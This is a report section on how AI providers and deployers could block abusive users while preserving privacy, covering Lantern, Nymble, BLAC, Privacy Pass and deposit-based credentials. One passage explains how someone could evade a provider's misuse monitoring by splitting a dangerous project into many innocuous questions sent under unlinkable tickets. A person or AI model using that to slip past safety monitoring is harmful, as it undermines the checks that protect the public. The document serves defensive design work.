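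A threshold gives less protection when the companies' mistakes have the same cause. If three apps use the same provider, a microbiology student who asks all three about the same coursework could receive three blocks that all come from one mistake.

The lack of a match proves even less, because someone who signs up with a new email address won't match anything. Phone numbers and payment details are harder to replace, but companies would have to collect them from every user to compare them.

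### What companies share now

The best-documented program for sharing warnings about users is Lantern, which the Tech Coalition, an industry alliance, launched in 2023 to fight child sexual exploitation. A company that finds such abuse on its service can share "signals" that may help other companies find the same people or material. According to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024* (2025), most signals are web addresses or hashes of images and videos, but some are email addresses and usernames.

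Companies shared 52,761 pieces of account information in 2024, or 18% of all signals. The Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025* counts only 6,941 for the following year, less than 1% of a total that had more than tripled. The Tech Coalition wants to reverse this decline and encourages companies to share several details about each offender so that others are more likely to find a match.

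To protect these details, the Tech Coalition vets each company in Lantern, requires it to sign a legal agreement and allows only trained staff access. Lantern doesn't depend on private set intersection. Meta's ThreatExchange platform hosts the signals. According to Meta's *ThreatExchange FAQ*, some organisations also use the platform to share email addresses from phishing scams.

Sharing identifiers seems to catch people. In a 2024 trial, one platform gave another a set of usernames, and the second platform took action against 73.5% of them. This was easy because the offenders had given out those usernames themselves so that other users could contact them for more material. But someone blocked by the homework app would probably not advertise their account at the counselling app.

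In another case, Meta shared Discord usernames and web addresses connected to a 17-year-old in Brazil who appeared to have coerced girls into making abuse images. The game platform Roblox used them to find alternate accounts of a user it had already banned. Across the programme, companies reported acting against at least 31,504 accounts in 2025, on top of any action by the company that shared the signal.

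Lantern doesn't let a signal trigger a penalty automatically. Each company has to investigate for itself and offer users an appeal. Even so, BSR identified serious risks in its *Tech Coalition Human Rights Impact Assessment*, which the Tech Coalition commissioned before the launch. BSR thought wrongful blocking could increase because signals lose context as they pass between companies. It also pointed out that if several companies close a person's accounts because of one false signal, the person has to appeal to each separately.

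Private matching could make appeals harder still. The counselling app would learn that an address was on the list but not why, so it would have little to investigate or tell the client. In a system like Password Checkup, the organisation that keeps the list wouldn't know about any matches, so it couldn't notice that one entry was causing problems at ten apps. A fair system would need a way to trace a disputed entry back to the company that made it, and that company would have to answer the appeal.

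OpenID Shared Signals is a narrower set of technical standards that lets one company send another an automatic alert about a particular account, for example that a thief may have taken it over or that the sender has disabled it. The alert can identify the account by an email address, a phone number or a code that both companies recognise. One type of alert reports that an address now belongs to someone else, which could keep the new owner from being blocked for the previous owner's conduct. The standards set the alert's format but don't hide the identifier from the company that receives it.

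### What AI companies exchange

OpenAI is one of Lantern's 35 current participants, according to the Tech Coalition's *Advancing child safety through signal sharing*. The Tech Coalition planned a working group for AI companies in 2026. But Lantern covers only child sexual exploitation, so OpenAI can't use it to warn other companies about someone seeking a biological weapon.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes a broader agreement. Companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI agreed through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to share information about national security and public safety risks. The agreement covers security flaws, unauthorised access to models, manipulation of models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. A persistent jailbreaker might count as a threat of manipulation,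 but the Future of Life Institute found that it was unclear in detail how companies use the agreement.

After the distillation campaigns, Anthropic said it was sharing "technical indicators" with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. It didn't list the indicators, so it is unclear whether they include information about individual end users.

No AI provider seems to have announced using private set intersection for end-user identifiers, and neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's instructions for deployers mention it. Google and Meta have both used the technique for other purposes, so lack of expertise can't be the whole explanation.

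A better explanation may be that providers have little to compare. Ion and colleagues' protocol assumes that both sides already use the same kind of identifier. If the homework app sends OpenAI a random code and the counselling app sends Anthropic a keyed hash, the protocol can't match the two. The deployers have the email addresses, so they would have to take part. After OpenAI blocked a code, the homework app could look up the student and add their address to a common list. But the app would be accusing one of its own users for the benefit of other companies, and it might have to defend that accusation.

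Providers could more easily compare lists of users banned from their own chatbots, because they have those users' email addresses. Anthropic's 11.4 million bans from the first half of 2026 would be a small list compared with Password Checkup's. But some of those users may have been banned only for signing up from an unsupported country, which would be a poor reason for OpenAI to turn them away.

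## Can an abuser be blocked without linking everyone's requests?

A provider could block an abuser without linking everyone's requests if a single request reveals the abuse. Researchers published working designs for this more than 15 years ago. The designs work much less well against someone who spreads a dangerous project over many harmless-looking questions, because the provider has to link those questions to detect the project.

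The early research was about Tor, a network that hides people's IP addresses by passing their traffic through several relays. Vandals repeatedly used it to deface sites such as Wikipedia, and websites that couldn't tell one Tor user from another blocked them all. The homework app's students face a similar risk when the app sends no identifiers.

### Nymble's tickets

Tsang, Kapadia and colleagues (2011), in *Nymble*, divided the work between two organisations, so that neither knows both who a person is and which website they are visiting. With the settings they suggest, the system works like this:

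1. Once a day, the user connects directly to the Pseudonym Manager. It sees the user's IP address and returns a pseudonym, which is a keyed hash of the address and the date.
2. The user then connects to the Nymble Manager through Tor, shows the pseudonym and names a website, such as Wikipedia. The Nymble Manager returns 288 tickets, one for every five minutes of the day.
3. The user shows Wikipedia the ticket for the current five minutes. Each ticket looks random, so Wikipedia can't tell that the 10:00 and 10:05 tickets belong to the same person.
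4. If the user vandalises a page, Wikipedia sends the ticket to the Nymble Manager with a complaint. It gets back a seed, a number from which it can calculate that user's tickets for the rest of the day.
5. Wikipedia refuses those tickets. At midnight everyone starts afresh, including the vandal.

The fourth step works because nobody can run a hash backwards. The Nymble Manager gives each user a secret starting seed and uses a hash function, f, to make each seed from the one before. Another hash function, g, turns each seed into the number on the ticket:

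next seed = f(current seed)

ticket number = g(current seed)

If Wikipedia complains at 3 pm about an edit made at 2 pm, it receives the 3 pm seed. It can run f forwards to midnight but not backwards, so it can't link anything the person did before 3 pm.

This lets each website decide for itself what counts as misbehaviour. A user who is unfairly reported loses a day's access, but the complaint doesn't reveal what else they did earlier that day. The user's software also checks the blocklist before showing a ticket and disconnects if the user is on it, so the website can't keep tracking a blocked person.

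The weak point is that users have to trust the two organisations not to work together. If they combined their records, they could see which IP address was visiting which website.

### Proving that a blocked ticket isn't yours

Tsang, Au and colleagues, in *BLAC*, removed the need for that trust. They first presented the design in 2007 and extended it in 2010. BLAC still has a manager who signs people up and may check who they are, but even the manager can't recognise them afterwards. Each user has a secret number, x, that nobody else knows. At every login, the user's software picks a random string, s, and calculates

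t = H(s, website)ˣ

where H is a hash function. The pair s and t is the user's ticket for that session. If the website later objects to something in the session, it adds the ticket to its blocklist.

From then on, everyone who logs in has to prove to the website that their own x didn't produce any ticket on the list. They use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

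In the same toy arithmetic as before, which uses remainders after dividing by 23, suppose a blocked ticket has a hash of 4 and a t of 18. A student whose secret is 7 would have produced 4⁷, which leaves a remainder of 8, so the ticket isn't theirs. A student whose secret is 3 would have produced 18, which matches t, so they can't complete the proof. The website never receives the student's secret or the 8.

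BLAC's stronger privacy makes it much slower than Nymble, because the proof has to cover every entry on the list.

| | Nymble, 500 blocked tickets | BLAC, 400 blocked tickets |
|---|---|---|
| Website's calculation per login | Under 1 millisecond | 460 milliseconds |
| User's calculation per login | Under 3 milliseconds | 730 milliseconds |
| Data for the blocklist check | 17 kilobytes | About 108 kilobytes |

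Nymble's whole procedure, including getting the pseudonym and tickets, took about two seconds with a remote server. BLAC's designers estimated that an eight-core computer could handle two logins a second with 1,600 blocked tickets. People edited the English Wikipedia at about that rate in March 2007.

On a homework app with five blocked students, BLAC would add little time or data to each login. But if the blocklist had 11.4 million entries, as many as Anthropic's bans in the first half of 2026, one login would take about nine hours and 3 gigabytes of data at the published rates. Those rates come from tests on a desktop machine that was slower than today's computers.

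Later designs reduce this burden. Rosenberg, Maller and Miers (2021) designed *SNARKBlock* to avoid server work that grows in proportion to the list. According to *ShadowBlock* (2025), they succeeded, but removing even one entry from the list forces all the remaining users to redo their proofs. That is a serious drawback for a provider that needs to reverse mistaken blocks.

### Tokens that limit but don't block

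Large companies already use a simpler system called Privacy Pass. *Privacy Pass is Anamorphic* (Kutyłowski and Sobolewski, 2026) describes it as a way to issue one-time anonymous tokens, originally to resist flooding attacks and spare people CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots. The paper lists Cloudflare, Google and Apple among the system's users and supporters.

According to Chainbound's *Private API Credits*, Cloudflare could have given everyone who solved a CAPTCHA a permanent code for skipping later ones, but the code would have let Cloudflare track them across the web. With Privacy Pass, the person's browser instead generates random tokens and masks them before Cloudflare signs them. The browser then removes the masks, and the signatures remain valid. When a token comes back, Cloudflare can check its own signature but can't tell whom it signed the token for.

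The search engine Kagi has adopted Privacy Pass too. A commenter in *Kagi search introduces Privacy Pass authentication* says the server hands out tokens A, B and C and later receives tokens it can't match to them. OONI's *Probe Security Without Identification* lists Apple's relay service and Google One's VPN as users of a related kind of blind signature.

These tokens don't let a provider block anyone. If a question about growing pathogens comes with one of them, the provider can't tell which user to stop giving tokens to.

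A newer type of credential at least limits how much each person can do. *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography* (2026), by Yun, Wood and Faz-Hernandez, engineers at Apple and Cloudflare, describes a credential that works up to a fixed number of times, with no way to link one use to another. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, adopted the design in October 2025 on condition that cryptographers approve it before the group's final review, according to the history of IETF's *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (2025). The design was still a draft in March 2026. Another draft, IETF's *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for ACT* (2026), covers credentials that hold a number of credits.

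Limits like these would only slightly slow down someone looking for a jailbreak. The testers OpenAI recruited for GPT-5 reported about one success per 100 attempts. A limit of 50 requests a day would spread 100 attempts over two days, and it might also cut off a student revising for an exam.

Sources disagree about whether anonymous credentials can support blocking. Cloudflare says they can help a website block a particular malicious user without identifying or tracking anyone. But IETF's *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026), a draft that builds on the rate-limited credentials, doesn't support lists of banned users. It calls abuse controls that rely on knowing the abuser's identity "incompatible with anonymous authentication". Both positions can be right, because Nymble and BLAC can block abusers without knowing who they are, but they need extra mechanisms that the draft leaves out.

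### A deposit that the provider can destroy

In *ZK API Usage Credits*, Davide Crapis and Vitalik Buterin propose a system, designed with AI in mind, that lets people pay for model calls without letting the provider link the calls to them or to one another. BitDegree's *New Ethereum Proposal Targets Private, Spam-Free AI Use* dates the proposal to 10 February and describes Crapis as the AI lead at the Ethereum Foundation and Buterin as a co-founder of Ethereum, a public blockchain.

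The user picks a secret number, k, and pays a deposit into a program on the blockchain, which adds a hash of k to a public list. Each request then comes with a ticket and a zero-knowledge proof that the user is on the list and can afford the request. The second part means proving that

(i + 1) × C ≤ D + R

where i is the number of earlier requests, C is the most that one request can cost, D is the deposit and R is the total refunded so far. In one of their examples, someone deposits $100 in digital dollars and makes 500 requests. That would work without any refunds if each request cost at most 20 cents. If an answer costs less than the maximum, the provider refunds the difference.

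To stop people from using a ticket twice, every request also includes two numbers, x and y, where

y = k + a × x

Here x is a hash of the message, and a is a secret number that is different for each ticket. The provider can't learn anything about k from one pair of x and y values, because many lines pass through a single point. But if someone uses the same ticket for two messages, the provider has two points on one line. Suppose they are x = 2, y = 11 and x = 4, y = 17. The line through them has a slope of 3 and meets the vertical axis at 5, so k is 5. Anyone who works out k can claim the user's deposit.

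This punishes people who cheat on payment, but not people who ask how to build a weapon. For misuse, Crapis and Buterin add a second deposit that the provider can destroy but can't keep, so it has no financial motive to make false accusations. The blockchain records each destroyed deposit with the ticket's code and any evidence the provider adds. Outsiders can see how often a provider destroys deposits, but not whom it has punished.

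The post doesn't explain how the program would determine whose deposit to destroy, since the ticket is meant to hide that. A rich abuser could also treat the deposit as a fee, and a microbiology student could lose money over a false alarm.

People who replied to the post found other problems. A user could deliberately use a ticket twice and reclaim their own deposit before the provider collected its payment. The provider could also link requests by the length of the answers and the time they took to produce.

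One commenter suggested hiding these differences by selling answers in a few standard sizes, and estimated that this would add 20% to 40% to the cost. Another, in *ZK API Usage Credits*, thought that having no refunds would multiply their costs by about 100, because they had to reserve more than $5 for requests that cost an average of one cent.

One team has built a demonstration of most of the proposal. The demonstration leaves out the anonymous rate limits and penalties, which would have made it slower and more complicated. Another commenter was building a prototype.

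### Forty harmless questions

If a student asks the homework app outright how to grow a dangerous pathogen, BLAC or Nymble would work well. That one request is all the evidence needed, so the provider can block the ticket without learning what else the student has asked.

But suppose the student splits the project into 40 questions that each look like biology homework. A stable identifier lets the provider link the questions, so it may recognize the project. If each question comes with a new ticket instead, they could be from 40 different students, and the provider has no reason to complain about any of them.

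Providers can detect some patterns without identifiers. If an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, the provider may recognise the wording even without knowing who sent it.

BLAC also offers a partial solution for requests that are only slightly suspicious. Its designers describe an extension, which they hadn't built, that blocks people from a website only after a chosen number of strikes. If a provider set the number at ten and gave a strike for each borderline request, a user with ten strikes would fail the login check, but the provider would never learn which strikes came from the same user. The extension wouldn't catch the student whose 40 questions all looked innocent.

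To catch that student, the provider has to link some requests before it suspects anyone. One compromise is to link them only for a limited time. If each Nymble ticket lasted a day instead of five minutes, all of the student's questions on Tuesday would carry the same ticket, and Wednesday's would carry a new one.

An ordinary identifier that changes every day would give the provider the same view, but a block on it would expire overnight unless the app intervened. With Nymble, the block would last for the rest of the set of tickets, which could cover a month. Thirty daily tickets would take only about 6 kilobytes, based on the size of the 288 tickets in the original design.

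Someone who asked one question a day would still escape notice. Catching the slow probing that OpenAI expects would require linking requests for weeks or months, which gives up most of the privacy these schemes offer. Daily tickets seem a good compromise for catching abuse within one conversation or evening.

### One credential each

None of these schemes works if a blocked person can easily get a new credential. Nymble's designers used IP addresses to limit this, but students at one school may share an address, so blocking one student could block the rest. The designers also considered email addresses, which are too easy to create, and passports, which people who want anonymity would be reluctant to show.

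People can also share credentials. Willison (2026) describes a market in which resellers pool access keys for AI models, some from free trials or stolen credit cards, and sell access at a discount. A provider that blocks one of those keys may block many people, and the abuser among them can move to another key.

The homework app could issue the credentials, since it already has an account for every student. The provider would then depend on the app's sign-up checks, just as it does with ordinary identifiers. The app would also need a rule for students who lose their credentials, because a replacement would come with a clean record. Tsang and colleagues suggest giving users who lose their credentials a linkable pseudonym for a while, and for longer if they lose them repeatedly.

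### Late discoveries and appeals

Under Nymble, a website must complain before the current set of tickets expires. If a set lasts one day, a reviewer who reads Monday's alert on Tuesday morning is too late. BLAC has no such deadline. PEREA, a faster follow-up by BLAC's designers, blocks a person only if the website discovers the abuse before that person has logged in a certain number of times after it.

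Appeals could work better under BLAC than they do now. A user can prove that a blocked ticket is theirs without giving their name, so a student could challenge a block with the provider directly. A microbiology student could also prove that they sent the rest of the term's questions, to show that the flagged one was coursework. The student would choose which requests to link, but the provider would need to have kept their text. If the appeal succeeded, the provider could remove the ticket from its list.

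### A chat service with no accounts to link

At least one AI chat service, the Open Anonymity Project's *oa-chat*, already uses blind signatures to give each session a new access key, so the provider can't use the key to link one session to another. To the provider, such a service may look like a deployer that sends no identifiers, and one abuser could cause all of its users to lose access.

Separate keys also can't hide what people write about themselves. In Brave's podcast *Your AI Chats Aren’t Private (And How “Unlinkable Inference” Can Help)*, the project's co-creator Ken Liu says that removing account details protects someone who asks where to get antidepressants in Palo Alto, but not someone who pastes in their CV and then starts an hour-long therapy session.
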